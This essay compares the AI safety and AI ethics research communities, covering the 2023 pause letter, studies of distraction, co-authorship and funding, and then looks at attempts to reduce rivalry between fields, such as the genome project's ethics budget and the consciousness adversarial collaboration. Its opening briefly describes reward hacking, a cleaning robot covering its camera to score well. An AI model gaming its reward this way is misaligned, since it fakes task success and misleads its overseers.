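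AI safety researchers study how to make AI systems reliable and keep them under human control as they become more capable. Many worry that misuse, or losing control of a system with harmful goals, could cause catastrophes, including human extinction. One of their standard problems is "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing its job. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no mess could cover its camera.

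*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a standard complaint about each community. The "distraction argument" is that AI safety draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. The "scoping argument" is that AI ethics researchers call for goals such as justice and inclusion without telling engineers what to change.

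### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The letter asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over all jobs, or eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also called for new regulators, independent audits, legal liability and public funding for technical safety research. By early May it had 27,565 signatures.

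The first work cited in the letter's footnotes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Its authors were unhappy that the letter cited it. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but accused it of "fearmongering and AI hype".

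Gebru and colleagues' best argument was about responsibility. AI systems cause harm because people and companies build and deploy them, and talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the software seem responsible. Meanwhile, companies were using artists' work without permission, and workers were suffering trauma from filtering the systems' output. Regulators could respond at once by making companies disclose their training data. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, instead of leaving decisions to technology executives or to academics who depend on the industry's money. One can accept all of this and still think a catastrophe is possible.

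Other parts of the statement were weaker. It accused the letter of addressing none of the ongoing harms, but the letter mentioned propaganda and jobs and proposed watermarks. The statement also called powerful digital minds "imaginary", which is harder to defend now that AI systems are much more capable.

Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, who said the letter's priorities benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute, had signed the letter. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) called present harms "deeply concerning" and said the institute had supported laws against them, including the European Union's AI Act.

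Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist who had signed the letter, made the safety side's complaint most clearly in a July 2024 blog post, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He wrote that people had asked him to stop discussing catastrophic risks because the subject would "suck all the air out of the room". He replied that even a small chance of extinction deserves attention. He argued that waiting for certainty could mean acting too late, because nobody knows when AI will match human abilities, and laws and treaties take years. He thought a request for silence would make sense only if his critics had a strong argument that catastrophe is impossible. He also thought the "infighting" helped companies avoid regulation that both groups wanted.

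Bengio compared this to asking people not to discuss long-term mitigation of climate change in case it harmed short-term adaptation, which he considered an unusual request. But many advocates of emission cuts had made a similar request when they treated adaptation as taboo, in case discussing it harmed mitigation.

Some of the criticism in 2023 went beyond disagreement, such as a June editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply by a former academic director of a Cambridge centre on existential risk, asked why people shouldn't care about both present and future risks.

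### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

The distraction argument depends on several claims that could each be false. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss one version, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. They suggest a simpler explanation for the timing, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development then made more people worry about extinction. Even if talk of extinction did increase investment, the argument would still need evidence that the investment made people neglect present harms.

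In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how these narratives affect the public in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how likely and how serious various outcomes were.

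The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on concern about immediate harms was mixed. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher. Judging from the p-value, the true effect there could be anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so the headlines are unlikely to have greatly reduced concern about immediate harms. Every group in that experiment thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

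Participants in the experiments could worry about every risk at once, but a funder with a fixed budget has to choose which to fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulation.

The evidence on governments is mixed. The American executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, even though extinction had been in the news for months. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to catastrophe. The organisers said other international bodies were already dealing with the other risks.

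### Who writes papers with whom

To find out how separate the two communities are, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for keywords from either field. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed, based on which field's keywords each contained.

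Next they drew a network in which a link joins two authors who have written a paper together, and calculated its "homophily", the share of links that join people in the same community. It was 83.1 percent. Their figures imply that for every 100 links between the communities, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%.

The share would have been about half if authors had chosen partners without regard to community, so the separation is real, at least among the authors these links cover. The totals include only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have left out authors with mixed records or assigned each to one side. That matters because 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network had mixed records.

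Roytburg and Miller's best-known result is that about 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, though their detailed results give this figure for authors. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and found that 88.1 percent passed through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. When they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors, the figure was still 86.4 percent. In most scientific networks, a few prolific people account for most of the connections, so the result shows little about the divide between safety and ethics.

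In another, more informative test, only 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled.

None of this measures hostility, since people write papers with colleagues who share their methods and often their building. A useful comparison would be the homophily of two AI subfields that get along, such as computer vision and language processing. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, which are especially important in AI safety.

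### Confrontation and neglect in 3,555 papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at how researchers write about the other field. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, many of them from 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it dealt with the other field's positions, and on how far it combined the concerns of both. Counting a score of 3 or 4 as high gives four modes of engagement. (The table omits 19 papers whose full text wasn't online.)

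| Mode | Engagement with the other field | Combination of concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

More than 95 percent of the papers were disengaged, and most never mentioned the other field. Only about one paper in 110 was confrontational. Even that figure overstates the hostility, because one of the confrontational arguments, that fear of losing control assumes AI systems work better than they often do, is a disagreement by the definition used here.

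Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from AI ethics. Such papers made up 1.48 percent of AI ethics papers and 0.34 percent of AI safety papers. This difference doesn't show that ethics researchers are more hostile, because criticism of technology is a normal subject for an ethics conference, and safety researchers do much of their arguing on internet forums that the study left out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention that some people dismiss ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers" or dismiss their problems as "non-technical".

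The classification is also fairly rough. The two researchers checked 272 papers, and at first their agreement with the model was only moderate (0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, but reading those reasons may have led them to adopt some of its mistakes.

Although AI safety and AI ethics are separate fields, researchers in both study how to explain an AI system's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, how to prevent misuse, and how to make a system follow human values. They usually approach these problems differently. An ethics researcher might want an explanation that helps a rejected applicant to appeal, while a safety researcher might look inside the model for signs of dangerous behaviour. Some topics are almost exclusive to one field,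 such as racial disparities and working conditions in ethics, or hidden "backdoors" and self-improving agents in safety.

Safeguards can also conflict. Some methods for reducing toxic language have made models more biased against marginalised groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think such conflicts are a good subject for critical bridging, which would include joint testing and structured debate, much like an adversarial collaboration. But they don't recommend bridging in every case, because disengagement lets people get on with their work and confrontation can expose whose evidence a field takes seriously.

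### Are there really two camps?

Both studies assume that there are two fields to compare. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) call this a "false binary", argue that there are many views about AI, and offer advice on avoiding an us-versus-them conflict. Social identity theory gives some reason to take this advice seriously, since the labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics" could encourage people to take sides.

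The pause letter supports their argument, since its signatories included Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Roytburg and Miller's data also support it, since 51 percent of authors with at least two papers were "mixed". That figure probably overstates how many people belong to both communities, because one paper with a keyword from the other field made an author "mixed". Among all 20,690 authors, including those with a single paper, the share was 18 percent.

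*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that people often define AI safety as mainly about catastrophe, and argues against a sharp line between catastrophic and other risks. On this view, a hospital's biased diagnostic tool is also a safety problem.

The camps do exist. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini places extinction on the same spectrum as more familiar risks, but still describes "two coalitions" and asks them to stop fighting each other. The conservation dispute was similar, with a few well-known people in opposing camps and thousands of colleagues whose opinions fit neither.

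### Money grew, but unequally

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown very quickly. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, previously called Open Philanthropy. It spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to an estimate quoted by the Longterm Wiki. Later figures come from Manifund, a smaller funder that compiles a list of other funders.

| Funder of AI safety, $ million | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
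|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |

These numbers are rough. Another version of the list, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, puts Longview's expected 2026 funding at $350 million and notes that some money may appear twice, when one funder gives to another. Still, Coefficient Giving's spending seems to have risen almost ninefold in two years, probably much faster than the number of researchers.

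Nobody appears to have published yearly funding totals for AI ethics, and the records for both fields are too incomplete to compare them properly from 2020. Grants to particular organisations suggest that funding for AI ethics has grown. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, $1 million over three years, or about $330,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, or about $550,000 a year. Its support for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $110,000 a year under a 2021 grant to about $440,000 a year under a 2023 grant.

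The largest recent commitment is Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme that ten foundations announced in October 2025 (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). It averages $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to spend on safety in 2026, and it also covers the arts, education and labour. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports $8 million in first pooled grants and another $10 million set aside for an open call. DAIR received $500,000, according to Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good*.

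Foundation grants are only part of the funding, because many researchers in both fields work for universities or companies. Some ethics researchers lost company jobs shortly before the pause letter. Twitter cut its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, and Microsoft closed its ethics and society team a few months later. Overall, funding was growing, faster for safety than for ethics, but parts of the ethics field had shortages.

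The 2023 dispute is hard to blame on unequal grants, because most of the known growth in safety funding came afterwards. Gebru had also criticized effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of that funding, in *Wired* in late 2022, before the letter. Public attention, by contrast, rose suddenly in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and then the letter. Gebru and colleagues objected to the letter's "positive media coverage" and its influence on regulation, and didn't mention research grants. The two fields also rely largely on different foundations, so safety grants rarely use money that ethics researchers could have received.

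Most of the recorded hostility consists of attacks on the other community's standing. Gebru and colleagues called longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, a "dangerous ideology", and others told safety advocates to stop talking. Some people on the safety side belittled ethics research in turn. There is no documented case here of either community blocking the other's grants, papers or appointments. Gebru and Mitchell lost their posts at Google in the months after the company objected to "Stochastic Parrots", but that conflict was with their employer.

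The dispute continues. Nobody has counted hostile statements over time, so it is unclear whether hostility has declined. Researchers from both fields now meet at the conferences of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, where Roytburg and Miller presented their study. They point out that even this association's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

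## Reserved budgets, mixed review panels and joint tests

Conferences that invite two fields can still put them in separate rooms. Funders and scientists have also tried changing who controls the money, who judges the proposals and who designs the experiments. Some of these arrangements have produced a good deal of joint work, but it is harder to tell whether they reduced hostility, because almost nobody measured it beforehand.

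### The genome project's ethics budget

A reserved budget is money that only one field or purpose can receive. One of the best known came from the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read the complete sequence of human DNA. Its American planners expected it to cost about $3 billion over 15 years. In 1988 James Watson, who ran the NIH's part of the project, announced that some of the money would go to research on its ethical, legal and social implications, or ELSI. The NIH set aside about 3 percent of its genome budget for this at first and later 5 percent, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, which ran the rest of the American project, set aside about 3 percent.

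Those shares of the planned $3 billion come to between $90 million and $150 million. That was a small cost to genetics but a large sum for bioethicists, lawyers and historians, who had received little federal research funding before.

Sherif's theory of group conflict gives a reason to expect good relations here. An ethicist had no need to argue that a sequencing machine was a waste of money, because that money could not have gone to her. Her budget also grew whenever the genome budget did, so she had some interest in the project's success.

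The programme paid for studies of how people respond to genetic tests, for expert groups on insurance and on the safety of testing, and later for research centres at several universities. In 2008 Congress barred health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. ELSI research had informed the debate over the law, but patients' groups and their allies in Congress had also spent more than a decade campaigning for such a law.

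Critics said the programme bought off the people best placed to object by making them depend on the project for grants. People often joked that it was a full-employment act for bioethicists. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the programme's advisory group, wrote in *The Clone Age* (1999) that Watson had told her he wanted a group that would talk endlessly and get nothing done. Andrews had resigned after disputes over the group's independence, and Watson enjoyed provoking people, so the remark is weak evidence of what he intended in 1988.

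Critics also said the programme isolated its researchers. A House committee complained in 1992 that the programme had no reliable way to turn their findings into policy. This criticism is easier to support, because the programme mainly gave grants to university scholars, who had no authority over geneticists or companies.

Nobody appears to have measured hostility between geneticists and ethicists before and after 1990. One could test the charge that the grants silenced critics by comparing what scholars published before and after winning a grant with what narrowly unsuccessful applicants published over the same years.

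Most of the open hostility to the genome project around 1990 came from other biologists. Some wrote to Congress and to *Science* to oppose it because they feared it would take money from small laboratories. A reserved budget can at best calm the group that receives it. These biologists received nothing from the ethics budget, and the ethicists who did had not been leading the campaign. Like the Green Climate Fund's rule on adaptation and mitigation, the ethics share divided the money roughly as intended, but its effect on relations between the groups is unknown.

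### How mixed panels judge unfamiliar fields

With separate budgets, fields don't have to judge each other, but many funders prefer to have one panel compare historians with economists. In *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont studied how such panels reach decisions. She interviewed members of twelve American panels that awarded fellowships and grants in the social sciences and humanities, and watched some of the panels at work.

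The panellists disagreed about what makes research good. In a summary by the sociologist Katelin Albert (2014), in *Erasing the Social from Social Science*, professors of literature and anthropology tended to stress theoretical elegance, while economists and political scientists stressed logical rigour. The panels still managed to agree on winners, partly because members followed some unwritten rules:

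- **Defer to expertise.** If only one member knows medieval history, the others usually accept her opinion of a proposal about it.
- **Use the applicant's standards.** An economist shouldn't reject an ethnography, a close study of one community, because it lacks a statistical test.
- **Set aside personal interests.** Members say so when they know an applicant, and they try not to push their own tastes.
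- **Don't trade votes openly.** Members do bargain over the last few places, but they are expected to give reasons that others could accept.

Rules like these could reduce hostility because a scholar who is turned down can believe that somebody who understood the work judged it fairly. They also give panellists a polite way to object, since it is easier to tell a colleague that she is applying the wrong field's standards than to accuse her of bias.

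Deferring to a discipline's expert works less well when the discipline is divided. If the only political scientist on a panel builds mathematical models, and the panel always defers to her, she can reject every interpretive proposal from her field. A different problem was that other panellists found philosophers difficult, partly because some philosophers thought only philosophers could judge philosophy.

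Lamont concluded that the panels mostly worked well, but the panellists were describing their own fairness, and programme officers had picked them partly because they were easy to work with. The panels also funded individual scholars, and a panel deciding whether a whole laboratory survives might be less courteous. Lamont and the Finnish researcher Katri Huutoniemi later compared these panels with Finnish ones and found that the customs depended on the panel's task, such as whether members ranked proposals against each other or only rated each one. Neither study measured how the disciplines treated each other before they shared a panel or outside its meetings.

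### Canada moves the social scientists

Before 2009, social scientists in Canada who studied health could apply either to the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR) or to the country's social science and humanities council. That year the government restricted them to the CIHR, where medical researchers dominated. The medical scientists who had opposed a catch-up budget for social science could no longer object that these applicants had another council to turn to.

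But the reform reserved no budget for social science, and at first it hardly changed the panels. Katelin Albert found that in autumn 2009, seven of the eight members of the Aboriginal health panel came from medicine, nursing or endocrinology. The population health panel had seven members from medical faculties, a physicist, a geographer and one senior social scientist. More social scientists joined over the next three years, though health professionals remained the majority.

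At a 2010 workshop for social scientists, a speaker compared applicants to travellers who refuse to learn the local language. Albert later recalled the speaker saying, "Just use our language; it's not that bad."

Albert then interviewed seven graduate students who had written or were writing CIHR proposals for qualitative research, and went through their drafts with them. Most had cut or disguised parts of their plans. One left out critical theory because she thought medical reviewers wouldn't understand it. Another removed feminist theory on her supervisor's advice. A student who wanted to study low-income women rewrote the project to sound useful to all women, and invented a hypothesis for research that was meant to begin without one. A student researching Aboriginal health added questionnaires and statistics that she considered unethical for the people she was studying.

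Most of these changes happened before any reviewer saw the proposals, so they are better evidence of what students and supervisors feared than of what the panels would have done. The fear had some basis, since reviewers criticised two of the students for not stating a clear hypothesis. But all seven came from one university, some were Albert's acquaintances, and researchers who had no trouble may have been less interested in talking to her. Several of the methods the students gave up are also controversial within social science.

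The Canadian case shows how a funder could mistake accommodation by applicants for good relations between fields. If applicants remove whatever the dominant field might dislike, the panel has less to disagree about and its records show less conflict. Nobody appears to have compared relations between the fields before and after 2009. It would help to know at least whether social scientists' success rates changed, and whether the medical scientists who had opposed the catch-up budget became friendlier to social scientists after serving on panels with them.

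### How an adversarial collaboration works

Reserved budgets and mixed panels leave the scientific disagreement alone. In an adversarial collaboration, rival camps design a study together after stating which results would count against each of them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did much to promote the idea. Projects differ, but a thorough one goes roughly like this:

1. **Choose a question.** The rivals look for a point on which their theories predict different things, and agree on who speaks for each theory.
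2. **State the risks.** Each side writes down its predictions and what would count as failure. The rules in American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* require each to accept that a success for its opponents' hypothesis casts doubt on its own.
3. **Agree on a referee.** The two sides or a journal may appoint a neutral person to settle disputes, though some teams do without one.
4. **Register the plan.** The team deposits the design and planned analysis before seeing the results, so that nobody can change the test to suit them.
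5. **Collect and analyse the data.** In small projects the rivals do this together. In large ones, neutral laboratories may do it.
6. **Publish whatever happens.** Both sides put their names to the results, and each may add its own interpretation.

Joint tests might reduce hostility because neither side can easily dismiss a method it has approved. The rivals also have to solve practical problems together, as the boys in the Robbers Cave experiment did with the broken-down truck.

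In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked participants in adversarial collaborations about their experience. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, mainly because they had to argue over definitions and methods. Conflicts were generally minor. Few participants gave up their theory, though one said that people become a little more open-minded.

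The survey almost certainly makes the method look better than it is. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, although the search found one failed project whose members published separate papers. Some of the rivals had been close colleagues beforehand, and one collaboration grew out of a friendly bet. Isch and colleagues had no measure of the rivals' relations before they began, so they can show at most that people who finish such projects usually remember them fondly.

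### Two theories of consciousness

The most ambitious adversarial collaboration so far has compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global workspace theory, which the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene helped develop, a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts the information widely. Integrated information theory (IIT), proposed by Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself. Its supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain.

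Planning for a joint test of the global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness began in 2018, with money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan, which Dehaene and Tononi both signed. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*.

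The 256 participants watched a series of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each visible for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Their only task was to spot a few target images. Brain scanners measured blood flow in 120 of them and magnetic fields in another 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

Each theory made predictions about the location, duration and coordination of brain activity:

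| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | Best at the back, with nothing gained by adding the front. **Confirmed** | At the front too. **Confirmed for the type of image, mostly not for the direction it faced** |
| How long does it last? | As long as the image is visible. **Passed the agreed test, but information about direction faded** | A burst at the front when the image appears and another when it disappears. **Only the first burst appeared** |
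| Which areas act together? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image is visible. **Only briefly** | The front and the areas that recognise images, briefly. **Not on the agreed measure, but yes on one added later** |

To find out where in the brain the information was, the researchers trained a computer program to tell from brain activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object. The program was right more than 95 percent of the time with electrode data from the back of the brain and about 70 percent of the time with data from the front. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

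The most serious problem for workspace theory was the missing second burst. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pattern, although the same method found it in 10 electrodes elsewhere. The worst result for IIT was the lack of lasting coordination at the back of the brain. That failure is a little less certain, because a related analysis had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas that the prediction concerned.

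Ferrante and colleagues say that they kept the theories' proponents away from collecting and analysing the data, but the separation wasn't quite complete. The contributor list in ARC-COGITATE's own account, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, names Melanie Boly both as a proponent of IIT and as a leader of the Wisconsin site that recorded from patients.

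#### What the camps conceded

Each camp conceded some ground before the experiment began by agreeing on what would count as a failure. Dehaene, Tononi and several allies also took the unusual step of co-authoring a paper stating that the results "substantially" challenge key tenets of both camps' theories.

Neither camp gave up its theory. The experiment tested where and when brain activity should occur, so supporters can change those details and keep the central idea. Each camp interprets the results in a separate discussion in the paper, and according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work* reports that Kahneman had warned the team not to expect the results to change anyone's mind, even if they clearly favoured one theory.

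### The pseudoscience letter

The worst hostility came from researchers outside both camps. In June 2023, almost two years before the *Nature* paper, the team presented preliminary results to more than 600 people in a New York theatre. Per Snaprud, a Swedish journalist who was on stage that evening, describes in *Scientists Portrayed as Mass Murderers* (2024) a giant screen showing successful predictions in green and failures in red, with the most green for IIT. Several news reports then called IIT a leading theory.

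Megan Peters, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, was in the audience and thought the event resembled a horse race. She objected that the team had shown the results to journalists before independent experts could check them, and that the experiment had never seriously threatened IIT's central claims.

Her former mentor Hakwan Lau also had a formal role. *Nature* asked him to review the paper, and he gave it a negative report that July, according to the *New York Times* journalist Carl Zimmer (2025). Lau, who has his own theory of consciousness, posted the review online in August. In September he, Peters and others published an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. Its 124 signatories included the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

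The signatories argued that the press had presented IIT as well established when many experts doubted it. They said the experiment hadn't tested the theory's core, and some believed no experiment could. They also pointed to IIT's stranger implications, such as the possibility that plants are slightly conscious, and said they had a duty to protect the public from misinformation.

Lau said he hoped the letter would reach young researchers, policymakers, journal editors and funders, according to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*. The letter was hostile in the sense used here, because it was meant to lower a rival theory's standing with the people who control money and publication. It may still have been sincere, and some of its criticisms may be right.

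#### The replies

Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who supports IIT, answered that the theory could be wrong but that it states its assumptions clearly. Liad Mudrik, who co-led the experiment, said that her team had just falsified one of IIT's predictions, which is hard to do with a pseudoscience. Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi's, complained that the letter singled out IIT for a weakness that other theories share. The philosopher David Chalmers doesn't support IIT, but he compared calling it "pseudoscience" to dropping a nuclear bomb on a regional dispute. Lau, who was working in Japan, found the comparison extremely insensitive.

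The philosopher Philip Goff wrote in The Conversation that "civil war" had broken out, and that both sides wanted to protect the field's respectability. The signatories feared that people would associate consciousness research with a bad theory, and their critics feared that outsiders would dismiss the whole field as pseudoscience. The latter happened at least once, a few weeks after the letter, when an examiner from another field opened the thesis defence of one of Mudrik's students by asking why they were discussing consciousness, which the examiner had just heard was pseudoscience.

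The letter doesn't show how common its view was. Nautilus cites an earlier survey at the field's main conference in which nearly half of respondents said IIT was definitely or probably promising.

#### Money and attention

Lau told Snaprud that the underlying problem was how researchers get funding. Public agencies have traditionally spent little on consciousness research, so researchers depend on a few private foundations set up by wealthy donors. One is Tiny Blue Dot, whose chief scientist is Koch. Lau thinks donors follow the news, and that this rewards scientists for publicity more than for good work.

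This is a plausible account of why media coverage of one theory could anger supporters of the others. But it comes from a participant, and neither he nor Snaprud gives figures for funding per researcher. Public money had been tight for decades, and private money had arrived more recently, so there is no evidence here of a new shortage. Lau said the quarrel had been going on for ten years before it escalated.

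#### After the letter

Mudrik and Lau met in person in June 2024 at a conference in Tokyo. The organisers had left no time in the programme to discuss the dispute. Snaprud, who listened to their conversation, found it respectful but not cordial. Lau said the people who wrote the letter had voted to keep the word "pseudoscience" in a longer article. He also said that the field was "doomed" and that he was leaving it to study the brain without the concept of consciousness.

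The longer article appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. Tononi and his allies replied in the same journal that the original letter had "much fervor and little fact". In the abstract of *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues said that the accusation itself exposed a crisis in the dominant view, which explains consciousness as a kind of computation. In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge and looked for lessons that could help the whole field.

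The experiment's publication a month later didn't settle much. Anil Seth, who supports neither theory, told Zimmer it was a "tremendous piece of work". Joel Snyder, a critic of IIT, said that other theories could have made the same predictions. Lau saw no sign that the results had affected either theory.

The joint work has continued. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the same theories in monkeys and mice. Tononi and Koch are co-authors, as is Lionel Naccache, a longtime supporter of workspace theory.

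### Did the test calm the dispute?

There is no sign that the test worsened relations between the two participating camps, and they have kept working together. It is hard to say that the test improved relations, because the camps may not have been very hostile to begin with. Lucia Melloni, another of the experiment's leaders, described the earlier situation as "parallel play", in which each camp ran its own studies and ignored the other's.

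The way the team announced the results probably worsened a different dispute, between IIT's supporters and researchers who had no part in the design. A 2021 survey counted 29 theories of consciousness, and a public contest between two of them gave both recognition that the other 27 couldn't get. Peters and Lau both traced the letter to the coverage that followed the event. Chalmers, who helped organise the event, later thought a quieter release might have been better. A similar letter might have appeared eventually anyway, since the critics had disliked IIT for years.

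A collaboration on money and happiness ended very differently. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising well beyond that. The two sides reanalysed Killingsworth's data on more than 33,000 American adults, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee.

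In a joint paper published in 2023, happiness continued to rise with income for most people, but among the least happy fifth or so it levelled off at about $100,000. The older survey's questions were good at detecting misery but couldn't distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones, so Kahneman and Deaton had mistaken a real plateau in unhappiness for one in happiness.

That dispute was much easier to resolve because it concerned one curve, the data already existed, and each side turned out to be partly right. Nobody's career depended on a theory that the result might disprove, and no third group had reason to feel left out. The case shows that an adversarial collaboration can end a disagreement, but it provides little evidence about how it affects hostility, because Kahneman and Killingsworth had shown hardly any.

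### Which design has the best evidence?

The table below ranks the designs by the strength of the evidence that each reduces hostility. Evidence that a design produces joint work is in a separate column, because two fields can collaborate extensively and still try to take each other's funding.

| Design | More joint work | Less hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adversarial collaboration | Strong: rivals have designed and published studies together | Weak: those who finished recall little conflict, but the consciousness test set off a fight with outsiders |
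| 2. Mixed panels with shared rules | Strong, but only for the length of a meeting | Weak: panellists describe fair treatment, without any comparison |
| 3. Reserved budgets | Moderate: they pay for new research, much of it done separately | None either way |
| 4. Opening one field's funder to another without reserved money | Some: newcomers apply and gradually join panels | None, and some newcomers felt pressure to hide their methods |

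Adversarial collaborations rank first by a small margin, mainly because somebody asked the participants directly about conflict. Particle physicists' joint priority lists would rank near the mixed panels. Stanford's reunited anthropology department is harder to place because many of the original opponents had left.

Of all these attempts to bring groups together, only Robbers Cave had a count of friendships across the divide both before and after.
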